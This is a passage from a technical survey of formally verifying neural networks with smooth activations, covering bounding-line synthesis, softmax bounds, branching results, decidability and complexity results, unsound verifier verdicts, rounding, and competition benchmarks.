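3. dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, tries to prove that the line is now valid on the whole interval. If it fails, LinSyn moves the line up by another millionth and asks again.

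Take a sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] with sample points at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The linear program returns 0.204z + 0.511, which meets the curve at 0.25 and 1.5 and is below it between them. The largest violation is 0.016, at z = 0.914, so raising the line by that amount gives 0.204z + 0.527. At the midpoint this is only 0.005 higher than the least-area line. (Paulsen and Wang use the same example, but the coefficients they print, 0.104 and 0.649, give a line that passes below the curve at two of the four sample points.) A poor result from the optimiser can slow LinSyn down but can't make its bounds unsound, because LinSyn returns a line only after dReal has proved that it is a valid bound.

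The same steps work for functions of several inputs, with planes in place of lines. Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with auto_LiRPA's step-by-step bounds on up to 100 inputs per network.

| Network | Certified, auto_LiRPA | Certified, LinSyn | Time, auto_LiRPA | Time, LinSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SiLU | 34% | 76% | 15 s | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 s | 814 s |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 3% | 35% | 69 s | 1,077 s |
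| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 s | 1,163 s |
| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 s | 1,074 s |

The LSTM is the exception because its products, such as σ(x)·tanh(y), multiply functions of two separate values. Treating the two factors as independent loses much less precision than treating z and σ(z) that way. Bounding the product as a single function may still recover some precision. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) looks for tighter planes around σ(x)·tanh(y) and carries them back through the network using DeepPoly's substitution.

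The GELU rows compare LinSyn with a method that α,β-CROWN has since replaced, so the gap would probably be smaller now. LinSyn also chooses its lines by area and never adjusts them to the property being verified. Kern and colleagues' SLiR has adjustable slopes, which remove that limitation for SiLU, GELU, Mish and activations learned during training.

### Softmax

A transformer processes a sequence of *tokens*, such as words or patches of an image. An attention layer gives each token a score for every token, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' entries. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For each token, the layer then outputs the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. A verifier therefore has to bound products, then a softmax, then more products.

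For scores x₁ to x_K, the first softmax weight is

p = 1/q, with q = 1 + e^(x₂ − x₁) + … + e^(x_K − x₁).

Earlier transformer verifiers used lines to bound each exponential and then 1/q, and the errors of the two steps accumulated. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, keep the bounds curved through both steps, with a convex function below p and a concave one above it. They take a tangent plane to each only at the end, which is sound for the same reason as a tangent line. They derive one pair of bounds from the formula above and a second from the logarithm, using ln p = −ln q. The logarithmic upper bound is always at least as tight as the other upper bound, but they prove the same for the lower bound only when there are two scores.

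With two scores, p is the sigmoid of x₁ − x₂, so we can compare its bounds with the lines from earlier sections. Suppose this difference lies between −2 and 2. The table gives the bounds on p where the scores are equal and p is exactly 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lines at each step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved, from 1/q | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved, from ln q | 0.324 | 0.665 |
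| Least-area sigmoid lines | 0.473 | 0.527 |

The curved bounds are a clear improvement, but a method designed for two scores does far better. Bounds that work for any number of scores lose a good deal of precision.

The best of Wei and colleagues' tangent planes raised the share of certified images on three small attention networks for MNIST, at a radius of 5/256. The share rose from 68 to 81 per cent on the smallest network, from 30 to 72 per cent on the middle one and from 13 to 41 per cent on the largest. On a transformer for film reviews, the gain was at most about two percentage points, so the softmax was probably not the main reason the bounds were loose there.

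Shi and colleagues later ran α,β-CROWN on the same three image networks, with 500 images each and almost the same radius. Without branching, it verified 444, 388 and 176 images. The dedicated softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues had verified 406, 358 and 206, which is more only on the largest network. With branching, α,β-CROWN verified 450, 455 and 232.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve a narrower problem exactly. By the time the backward pass reaches a softmax, the verifier needs only a lower bound on

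c₁p₁ + … + c_Kp_K,

where the c's are fixed numbers and each score has its own interval. This sum is a weighted average of the c's. Raising one score pulls the average towards that score's c, so at the minimum, every score whose c is below the average is at its upper limit and every score whose c is above it is at its lower limit. After sorting the c's, the verifier only has to try each of the K + 1 places where the switch could happen.

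Suppose the c's are 0, 1 and 3 and every score lies between −1 and 1. With all three scores at −1, the softmax-weighted average is 1.33. Raising the first score to 1 lowers the average to 0.43. Raising the first two gives 0.66, and raising all three gives 1.33. The minimum is 0.43, so no sound method that uses only the c's and the intervals can give a lower bound above 0.43.

On a one-layer network that distinguishes zeros from ones, this raised the certified share from 20 per cent with plain CROWN to 78 per cent at a radius of 0.03. On all ten digits at the same radius, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. Results were mixed against tuned lines, and alpha-CROWN did better on one of the blocks tested. The exactness also holds only up to the softmax. The scores all depend on the same input, so they usually can't all reach their worst limits at once, and the fixed c's don't account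 for the values also changing with the input. Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested only single attention blocks, so their results don't show how these losses add up in a deep transformer.

### Where GenBaB's gains come from

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on LSTMs, small vision transformers (ViTs) and a power-grid control problem. ViT-1-6 has one layer and six attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. LSTM-7-32 reads an MNIST digit in seven slices and has 32 hidden neurons. The other LSTMs and the ViTs classify CIFAR-10 images.

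In the power-grid problem, a network receives the demand for electricity and proposes how much each plant should generate. The verifier checks whether the plan keeps violations of physical constraints, such as the balance of power, within limits. Those constraints contain sines, products and squares, so the verifier has to bound these operations along with the network.

The "possible" column leaves out problems for which an attack found a counterexample, as it did for one of the 23 power-flow problems.

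| Model | Possible | No branching | Splitting only ReLUs | Splitting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-1-3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| ViT-1-6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| ViT-2-3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| ViT-2-6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| LSTM-7-32 | 98 | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 |
| LSTM-4-32 | 100 | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 |
| LSTM-4-64 | 100 | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 |
| Power flow | 22 | 16 | 18 or 21 | 22 |

Most of the gain from branching on the transformers came from splitting ReLUs. On ViT-1-6, branching on general functions raised the number of proofs from 3 to 72, but splitting ReLUs alone reached 70. Over the four transformers, branching added 220 proofs, and ReLU splits alone account for 213 of them. These transformers have ordinary ReLU layers between their attention layers. Splitting a ReLU once removes that neuron's whole error, while splitting a product once leaves half the volume. The LSTMs, which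 have no ReLUs to split, gained only two to five proofs each.

For power flow, splitting only ReLUs verified 18 problems with the older branching score, FSB, and 21 with GenBaB's own score, so choosing better ReLUs added three proofs. Splitting the other functions as well added only one more, which completed the benchmark.

Shi and colleagues didn't test the opposite restriction, splitting everything except the ReLUs, so their figures don't show how much splits on products and exponentials would help by themselves. This matters because many transformers, including standard ViTs, use GELU where these models use ReLU, and so have no ReLUs to split. A residual network (a convolutional design with shortcut connections) that Shi and colleagues trained with GELU provides better evidence for such networks. Every split in it is on a curved function, and branching raised the number of verified properties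 from 24 to 74.

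## When an exact answer is out of reach and when a verdict is wrong

Verification is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer for every problem, however long it takes. It is decidable for ReLU networks because there are only finitely many linear cases to check. Nobody knows whether it is decidable for sigmoid networks.

### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's question

Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". He then asked whether this remains true if statements may also use the exponential function. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) considered networks that may contain ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common activation equal to ln(ReLU(z) + 1). They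 showed that verifying these networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

One half of the proof is short. The equation y = σ(z) is the same as

(e^z + 1)y = e^z,

so anyone who could decide statements with exponentials could also verify the network.

The other half builds a logarithm out of activations. Take x between 0 and 1, and let x = σ(a), x = tanh(b) and c = ln(x + 1), which is NLReLU applied to x. Then a is ln x − ln(1 − x) and 2b is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x), so

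a − 2b + c = ln x.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so a network's linear constraints can also express multiplication. Isac and colleagues could then encode enough of Tarski's problem that a method for deciding the encoded part would settle the whole problem.

Without NLReLU, the construction only gets as far as ln x − ln(1 + x), so the theorem doesn't show that verifying networks with only sigmoids is as hard as Tarski's problem. An algorithm for verifying these networks might exist even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer. Isac and colleagues list removing NLReLU among their goals for later work.

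It is still unknown whether the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that it is if Schanuel's conjecture is true, as *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) recounts. The conjecture limits which polynomial equations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. In June 2026, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) still relied on a version of it, and in September *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still described decidability as conjectural.

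*Verisig* (2018) proves, without the conjecture, that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their weights. Isac and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover GELU, which uses the normal distribution, or sine. Arithmetic with both the exponential and the sine is undecidable, because the sine's infinitely many evenly spaced zeros can represent the whole numbers. This doesn't carry over directly to sine networks, because a verifier works on a bounded region, where each neuron's input can reach only finitely many of those zeros.

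### When splitting must finish

The open question matters less in practice because splitting settles every problem except those with a margin of exactly zero, where the true minimum m of h over the input region is 0. This holds if the verifier keeps halving input boxes, recomputes all bounds in each box and evaluates h at the centre. It must also eventually process every open box, and the error of its bounds must shrink to zero as the boxes shrink.

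- If m > 0, the error eventually falls below m in every box. All the bounds are then positive, and the property is proved.
- If m < 0, h is negative at some input and, because h is continuous, at all inputs close to it. The verifier can never close the box around that input, so it keeps halving it until a centre lands among the violations.
- If m = 0, the box that contains the minimum never gets a positive bound, because that would be unsound. The only counterexamples to h > 0 are the points where h is exactly zero, and the centres may miss them forever.

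The same reasoning applies to splits on neurons if the verifier fully enforces the conditions that define each piece. A verifier that tunes its multipliers for a fixed number of steps may not fully enforce those conditions.

Asking for h ≥ 0 instead of h > 0 doesn't rescue the third case. Consider

h(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1,

which is zero for every x. On any piece of the interval, a lower line for σ(−x) amounts to an upper line for σ(x). The bound on h is therefore minus the largest gap between a lower and an upper line for the same curve. That gap is positive on every piece, since a sigmoid is nowhere straight, so no finite number of splits proves h ≥ 0. ReLU has no such trouble. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is also always zero, and one split at zero proves it.

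A little slack makes the sigmoid example easy again. On [−2, 2], about 440 pieces are enough to prove that h > −0.000001.

Exact ties are also rarer than one might expect. In the running example, h = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂) has the minimum 7σ(−2) − 1/2. By Lindemann's theorem, e² is not the root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so this minimum can't equal a fraction. For any fraction c, the minimum is therefore strictly above or strictly below c, and splitting settles whether h > c holds. Schanuel's conjecture would extend this reasoning to far more complicated combinations of exponentials, which is how it helps an algorithm recognise true ties.

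### Allowing a tolerance

The alternative is a *δ-complete* procedure, which does not have to decide ties. Given a small positive number δ, it reports either that the property holds or that some input violates a version of the problem whose constraints are loosened by δ. The first answer is an ordinary proof, but the second may indicate either a real violation or a near miss. dReal, the solver that LinSyn uses to check its bounding lines, works this way, and *Verisig* argues that sigmoid verification is decidable in this weaker sense.

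In the running example the minimum is 0.3344. With δ = 0.001, applied only to the output, the permitted answers are as follows.

| Property | True? | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| h > 0.33 | yes | proved |
| h > 0.334 | yes | proved, or violated within δ |
| h > 0.34 | no | violated within δ |

A tolerance on the output is easier to interpret than a tolerance on every neuron, because later layers can magnify an early error. Isac and colleagues show that it loses no generality, because adding a few neurons turns any property made of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" into a question about a single output. For instance, −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q) is at least zero exactly when both p and q are. They leave open how a tolerance on the output relates to one on every neuron.

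### How hard each version is

Knowing that a problem is decidable does not tell us how long it takes to solve. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) brings together results on exact and tolerant verification. The exact results, from Wurm (2023, 2024), use the *existential theory of the reals*, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This problem is decidable and at least as hard as any problem in NP.

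A squaring activation shows the connection. Since

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2,

a network that can square can also multiply, and so can encode any such system. Wurm's results assume that networks may also contain neurons that pass a value on unchanged.

| Version | Activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ReLU | NP-complete |
| Exact | any non-linear polynomial | complete for the existential theory of the reals |
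| Exact | any function that equals a non-linear polynomial on some interval | at least that hard |
| Exact | exponential, ELU, Gaussian, arctan | at least that hard |
| With tolerance | sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish, ELU, softplus, arctan, Gaussian | NP-complete |

The exact rows include arctan but not sigmoid or tanh. All three are S-shaped, but the proof depends on recovering an exponential from the activation, and an S shape alone doesn't make that possible.

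For the tolerant version, take the set of outputs that count as violations. The program must report a violation if some output comes within δ of this set, and must report none if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. Bournez and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete even for networks with at most six neurons in each layer. The activation has to meet three conditions:

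1. It is continuous and not a polynomial.
2. At some point it has a continuous, non-zero slope.
3. A program can compute it in polynomial time, along with a limit on its slope over any bounded interval.

Sine isn't in their table but meets all three. Softmax and attention are outside the theorem.

The hardness proof starts from ReLU networks with four neurons per layer and approximates them with networks that use smooth activations. A smooth activation is almost linear near a point where its slope isn't zero, so one neuron can pass on a value nearly unchanged. With a sigmoid, for example, (σ(0.1x) − 0.5)/0.025 turns x = 1 into 0.9992. Four neurons pass on the values and two more approximate the ReLU. The gap between δ and 2δ is large enough to allow for the approximation error.

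Isac and colleagues had already cited a proof that computing a network's range to within a given error is NP-complete for sigmoid as well as ReLU. The new theorem adds that narrow layers don't make the problem easier. Allowing a tolerance therefore puts curved activations in the same complexity class as ReLU. That is far better than possible undecidability, but it still doesn't provide an algorithm that is fast on every network. These results concern worst-case networks built to imitate computers, and Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

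### Ninety-six proofs where at most 92 are possible

The hard problems discussed so far leave the verifier without an answer. A wrong answer is worse, and even a method that is sound in theory can give one.

Wu and colleagues reported that their refinement loop proved robustness for 96 of 100 MNIST images on a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, at a radius of 0.015. Shi and colleagues attacked the network and found that at most 92 of the properties can be true. If both groups used the same images and radius, at least four of the proofs are false. Other verifiers proved far fewer properties on this network. PRIMA and VeriNet each proved 56, and α,β-CROWN proved 62.

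Shi and colleagues conclude only that the result is probably not fully valid, and they don't identify a cause. Since the refinement loop has a soundness theorem, the error is more likely to be in the code, the underlying solver or the way the experiment was run. The same program's counts on three other sigmoid networks are well below the limits set by attacks, but this is only weak reassurance because a count reveals an error only when it exceeds the limit. A smaller count can still include false proofs. Comparing the two sets of results image by image would be a stricter check.

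Attacks can also miss violations. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in a vision-transformer benchmark as proved, and no other tool found a counterexample for any of them. The organisers later found Marabou's results unsound because of problems with an external solver.

### Planting counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoid relying on attacks by building networks whose violations they know in advance. They choose a random image, pick a point near the edge of the ball around it and train the network to misclassify that point but resist attacks everywhere else. These aims conflict, so they require only a small error at the planted point and train against the attacks from the last 300 rounds, not just the newest. They then discard every planted point that a much stronger attack can find.

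This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. A verifier that reports any of these properties as proved is wrong. The tests exposed false proofs in three tools:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made false claims on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of an image by its mean. Both tools use auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed this.
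- The 2023 version of Marabou falsely proved all ten properties on a tanh network and 19 of 20 on vision transformers. Its developers suspect the link to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

No tool made a false claim on a sigmoid network, but this is weak evidence that the tools are sound. The two sigmoid networks contain only 11 hidden counterexamples, and some tools found some of these by attack before attempting a proof. On the tanh networks, no tool except the faulty Marabou proved any property, even among the ordinary ones without planted violations, so the other tools' lack of false claims there is even weaker evidence.

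The benchmark is also insensitive to small errors. Zhou and colleagues put deliberate bugs into two verifiers and increased their severity until a false proof appeared. This required shrinking the verifier's intervals by 26 to 50 per cent or discarding 38 to 45 per cent of the new subproblems. An error in the seventh decimal place of a bounding line would almost certainly go unnoticed.

VNN-COMP adopted a version of the benchmark in 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this version used only ReLU networks, and every property in it was false. Zhou and colleagues had included ordinary properties in the original benchmark so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

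### Rounding

Even a program without bugs computes with rounded numbers, and rounding can make a bound invalid. The least-area upper line for the sigmoid on [−2, 2], given to four decimals, is 0.2041z + 0.5273. At z = −2 this line has the value 0.1191, but the sigmoid has the value 0.1192. The exact line meets the curve at this endpoint, so rounding has put the line slightly below the curve there and, strictly speaking, it is no longer a valid upper bound.

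Most networks use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so the same thing happens with them on a smaller scale. The computed exponential and the point of contact that the search returns are both approximate. Tangents through an endpoint are especially vulnerable to these errors because they have no slack at that endpoint. Rounding affects ReLU's chords too, but a ReLU verifier doesn't have to approximate an exponential.

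Rounding errors also build up in sums. A standard worst-case estimate of the error in adding n products is n times the rounding unit (about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers) times the sum of the products' absolute values. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, if those absolute values add up to 10, the estimate is 0.0006. Typical errors are much smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

The network itself also runs on rounded arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers check the wrong network, because they bound an ideal one that uses exact arithmetic, while the deployed one rounds at every step. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic that rounds downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, and 1 when the two large numbers cancel first. *TAO* (2025) notes that the order can change between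 runs or machines, as software merges operations or schedules them differently. One set of weights can therefore give several slightly different networks, and a proof about the ideal one may fail for some of them.

Verifying a deployed network is decidable in theory, because the network has only finitely many possible inputs and a program could try them all. In practice there are far too many to try. Modelling the arithmetic exactly is also hard. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks with quantised, low-precision numbers is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete.

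### Guarding against wrong verdicts

The direct remedy for rounding in the verifier is *outward rounding*, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the four-decimal example, a line with slope 0.2041 needs an intercept of at least 0.527403 so that it doesn't fall below the curve at −2. Rounding the intercept up gives 0.2041z + 0.5275, which is valid and loosens the bound very little. The program has to round this way at every step, including the exponential, where it needs a known limit on the error in the library's result. Ordinary matrix routines on graphics processors round to the nearest number, so a fast verifier would more likely compute normally and subtract an error allowance from the final bound.

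An allowance can also cover the deployed network if it includes the largest difference between the ideal and the rounded output. A bound of 0.3 is easily large enough to hold up after this allowance, but a bound of 0.00001 may be too small to prove anything. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the rounded computation directly and cites a sound floating-point verifier based on integer programming.

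VNN-COMP faces the same difficulty when it judges counterexamples. Earlier rounds accepted inputs that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another tool's counterexample to it was accepted. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against tools that claimed a proof. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect answer, as many as it earns for 15 correct ones. The organisers recompute every output with one fixed program, but they admit that this program also rounds, so convention still decides the closest cases.

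Checked proofs guard against bugs as well as rounding errors. The verifier records its splits, lines and multipliers, and a much smaller program uses exact fractions to check that the pieces cover the whole region, that every line stays on its side of the curve and that the sums are right. The search that found them then doesn't have to be trusted, so its developers can focus on making it fast. Zhou and colleagues note that some verifiers already produce such proofs, but that each method works with only one particular verifier.

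For a sigmoid, the checker also needs trustworthy facts about the curve. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) proves some of these facts in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each logical step by machine. It proves that the sigmoid always rises and derives a formula for all its derivatives, including the second, which the rules for chords and tangents depend on. The paper does not build a verifier, and someone would still have to connect its theorems to the numbers that a real verifier produces.

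## How much precision is lost in practice

Loose bounds make a sound verifier leave true properties unproved, certify smaller radii, take longer, or work only on smaller networks. These effects are partly interchangeable, because more time or a smaller radius can turn an unproved property into a proved one. A measurement of one effect therefore means little unless the experiment holds the others fixed.

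Average running time is an especially poor measure because a stronger verifier solves harder problems, which take longer and can raise its average. Shi and colleagues instead count how many properties each method proves within a given time. They consider a network size feasible if the method proves at least 20 of 100 hard properties. By that threshold, α,β-CROWN with branching can handle a sine network with four layers of 500 neurons. Without branching, it falls short even at 100 neurons per layer.

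### What an undecided property means

The number of true properties is usually unknown, but it is at least the number that a sound verifier proves and at most the number that survive an attack. On one of Shi and colleagues' sigmoid networks for MNIST, the best verifier proved 71 of 100 properties and 93 survived the attack, so the verifier missed between 0 and 22 true properties. A stronger attack might lower the 93, so these two numbers don't determine how much of the gap is lost precision.

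Attacks sometimes miss violations. The designers of the power-grid benchmark chose perturbations for which a simple gradient attack found no counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still found counterexamples to 5 of the 69 properties in the 2025 competition.

### Eight MNIST networks

Shi and colleagues' MNIST experiment compares the largest number of tools on the same smooth networks. Each row of the table covers the first 100 test images, and the last column gives the number of properties for which the attack found no counterexample. DeepPoly and CROWN use fixed lines, PRIMA adds joint constraints on groups of neurons, and VeriNet combines fixed lines with splitting. "Tuned" is α,β-CROWN without branching, and GenBaB is the same program with branching.

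| Network | Radius | DeepPoly | PRIMA | VeriNet | CROWN | Tuned | GenBaB | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 65 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 43 | 73 | 81 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 38 | 56 | 56 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid convolutional | 0.014 | 30 | 51 | – | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 38 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
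| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 39 | 68 | 30 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 52 | 16 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh convolutional | 0.005 | 16 | 30 | – | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

VeriNet has no result on the convolutional networks because it needed a commercial solver licence that Shi and colleagues couldn't get. They took the DeepPoly and PRIMA figures from PRIMA's developers, so those tools ran under different conditions. The table omits Wu and colleagues' refinement loop, whose count on the sigmoid 9×100 network is disputed.

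No fixed relaxation is best on every network. CROWN proves more properties than DeepPoly on six of the eight networks, including sigmoid 6×100 (53 against 30) and the tanh convolutional network (55 against 16), but fewer on tanh 6×100 (18 against 38). Researchers consider the two methods equivalent on ReLU networks, so most of the difference here probably comes from the choice of bounding lines.

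The column totals show roughly where precision is lost. Using the better of DeepPoly and CROWN on each network, fixed lines prove 406 of the 800 properties. Tuning the lines raises this to 553, and branching raises it to 585. At most 766 properties are true, which leaves 181 undecided, or 23 per cent of the total. Tuning recovered far more than branching did on these networks, but on the filtered CIFAR-10 problems branching roughly doubled the number of properties proved.

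### Why branching stalls

On the sigmoid 9×100 network, tuned lines prove 62 properties, and adding branching proves no others. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds on the remaining properties are too loose, possibly because these networks were not trained for robustness.

Branching takes far longer when the first bound is loose. Suppose the first bound on h is −0.1 and every split raises the bound by 0.01 in both halves. Each branch then needs ten splits to reach zero, which makes 1,024 subproblems. If the first bound is −0.3, each branch needs 30 splits, which makes about a billion. Real splits don't all help equally, but the number of subproblems still grows exponentially with the initial shortfall. Branching can therefore close a small gap in a few minutes but make almost no progress on one a few times larger.

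Wide intervals also make each split less useful. Suppose a neuron's input stays between −2 and 2, but loose bounds in earlier layers give the verifier the interval [−8, 8]. Before any split, the least-area lines enclose an area of 0.218 over the true interval and 6.6 over the loose one, and splitting the loose interval at zero still leaves 3.7. The verifier could split at −2 and 2 to isolate the true range, but it would then have to prove that no inputs fall in the two outer pieces. A 9×100 network has 900 neurons that might need such splits. GenBaB doesn't recompute the other neurons' intervals after a split, so splitting a neuron in an early layer doesn't tighten the intervals in later layers.

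The loss of precision grows with depth, at least in some architectures. Zhang and colleagues list average certified radii for sigmoid networks under several fixed relaxations. The table compares their results for VeriNet and RobustVerifier, which uses looser bounding lines, on convolutional networks for MNIST. Each network's true radius is the same for both tools, so the ratio of their results depends only on the tools.

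| Layers | VeriNet | RobustVerifier | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0472 | 0.0464 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.0543 | 0.0522 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.0550 | 0.0513 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.0588 | 0.0541 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.0882 | 0.0685 | 22% |

The loss of precision from looser bounding lines grows from 2 to 22 per cent as the networks get deeper. The certified radii also grow, presumably because the deeper networks happen to be more robust, so a small radius isn't by itself a sign of lost precision. On the fully connected MNIST networks, however, RobustVerifier's shortfall stays between 14 and 16 per cent from three layers to six.

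### Are smooth networks harder than ReLU networks?

Before any splitting, a single sigmoid can lose less precision than a single ReLU, even when their pre-activation intervals have the same width. For a ReLU on [−0.5, 0.5], the best pair of bounding lines is 0.25 apart, or half of the neuron's output range. For a sigmoid on [0.8, 1.8], where it bends most sharply, the best pair is 0.012 apart, or 7 per cent of the output range. If both intervals shrink tenfold around their centres, the ReLU still loses half its output range, while the sigmoid's loss falls below 1 per cent.

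ReLU has two advantages that offset this. Many ReLUs are stable and so lose no precision, and splitting an unstable one once removes its loss completely. Only experiments can show which effect is larger in a whole network. A fair test would run the same verifier, with the same images, radius and time limit, on a ReLU network and a smooth one of the same shape, trained by the same method to the same accuracy.

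Shi and colleagues compared four smooth activations on CIFAR-10, using the same training method, radius and time limit for each. On networks with four layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB proved 82 properties with GELU, the activation most like ReLU, 60 with sine, 58 with sigmoid and 49 with tanh. But each network was tested on its own set of 100 images, chosen after removing those that plain CROWN could already verify on that network. If an activation makes many properties easy to prove, its count leaves them out. The ReLU network was tested on a different set of 1,000 properties, so its results can't be compared directly with these.

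The difference between sigmoid and tanh is a useful warning about such rankings. The two functions are the same curve on different scales:

tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

A tanh network can be converted into a sigmoid network with exactly the same outputs by doubling the weights and biases that enter each neuron, doubling the weights that leave it and adjusting the next layer's biases. Every valid bounding line can be converted too. The difference between 49 proofs for the tanh network and 58 for the sigmoid network must therefore come from the trained weights, the filtered images or the way the program handles each function, and not from the shape of the curve.

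The same confounders affect any comparison with ReLU, and so do others. A less accurate network may be easier to verify, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. The software can also favour ReLU, because α,β-CROWN can pass small ReLU networks to an integer-programming solver, which encodes a ReLU exactly but a sigmoid only approximately. Lyu and colleagues tested ReLU and sigmoid networks of equal size, but the gains they report from tuning measure how poor the fixed lines were, and a network with a large gain may still be the easier one to verify.

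### Smooth functions in the competitions

Several benchmarks in the 2025 competition contained sigmoids, sines or softmax, including these five:

- *dist-shift* places an image generator with sigmoid outputs in front of an MNIST classifier, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments.
- *nn4sys* contains networks that replace parts of computer systems, such as a database index.
- *ml4acopf* is the power-grid problem.
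- *ViT* contains two small vision transformers.
- *yolo* is a simplified object detector.

The table shows how many properties each of three tools settled, by proof or counterexample. PyRAT is a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List.

| Benchmark | Properties | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist-shift | 72 | 72 | 71 | 72 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 40 | 120 |
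| ml4acopf | 69 | 63 | 39 | – |
| ViT | 200 | 125 | 83 | 67 |
| yolo | 72 | 61 | 40 | 52 |

α,β-CROWN left 92 of the 607 properties unsettled, 75 of them on the transformers. Other tools may have settled some of those. The organisers also list vision transformers, which use softmax, in two further benchmarks, cGAN and LinearizeNN, and α,β-CROWN settled all 81 of their properties. The image-generator problems in dist-shift, which took Wu and colleagues' refinement loop a minute or more each in 2022, no longer separate the best tools.

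Two other entries reported many properties as true, but these counts can't all be read as proofs. SobolBox reported 107 properties on nn4sys and 54 on ml4acopf as true, but it only samples the network and searches for its extremes, and its developer describes such verdicts as unsound. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, reported 71 of the 72 yolo properties as true, ten more than α,β-CROWN, but that figure may depend on a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a ReLU benchmark in the same competition, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as true, and 19 of those verdicts counted as wrong once the organisers accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth.

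The competition also gives a rough idea of how much non-ReLU operations reduce the size of network that can be verified. The two transformers have about 70,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN settled 62.5 per cent of their properties and 64.5 per cent of those on two ReLU networks for CIFAR-100, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Both benchmarks had a time limit of 100 seconds and excluded properties that plain CROWN could prove. The ReLU networks were therefore at least 30 times larger for about the same success rate. But the ReLU networks' developers had used CROWN's bounds during training, and 29 of the 129 properties settled on those networks were settled by counterexamples, which the transformer benchmark had mostly filtered out. Attention also involves products as well as smooth functions, so curved activations alone don't account for the factor of 30.

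Support for smooth functions has since widened. In 2025, ml4acopf, ViT and yolo were in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include. In 2026, all five benchmarks from the table were in the regular track, where they made up 607 of the 3,373 properties. Seven of the 13 tools signed up for the whole track, but Ladner and colleagues count only α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer, Vibecheck, which came second, as taking part in every benchmark. Two tools, Bright and nnenum, still target ReLU networks.

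A tool may accept a smooth network without being able to split its curved neurons. PyRAT's developers describe splits only on inputs and ReLUs. α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, settled 3,164 properties in the regular track and left 209 unsettled, counting ReLU and smooth benchmarks together. The organisers' baseline tool, SuperSimple, runs an attack and then CROWN with fixed and tuned lines, without branching. It reported 544 properties as proved, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of that difference comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple produced no results.

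### Training for verifiability

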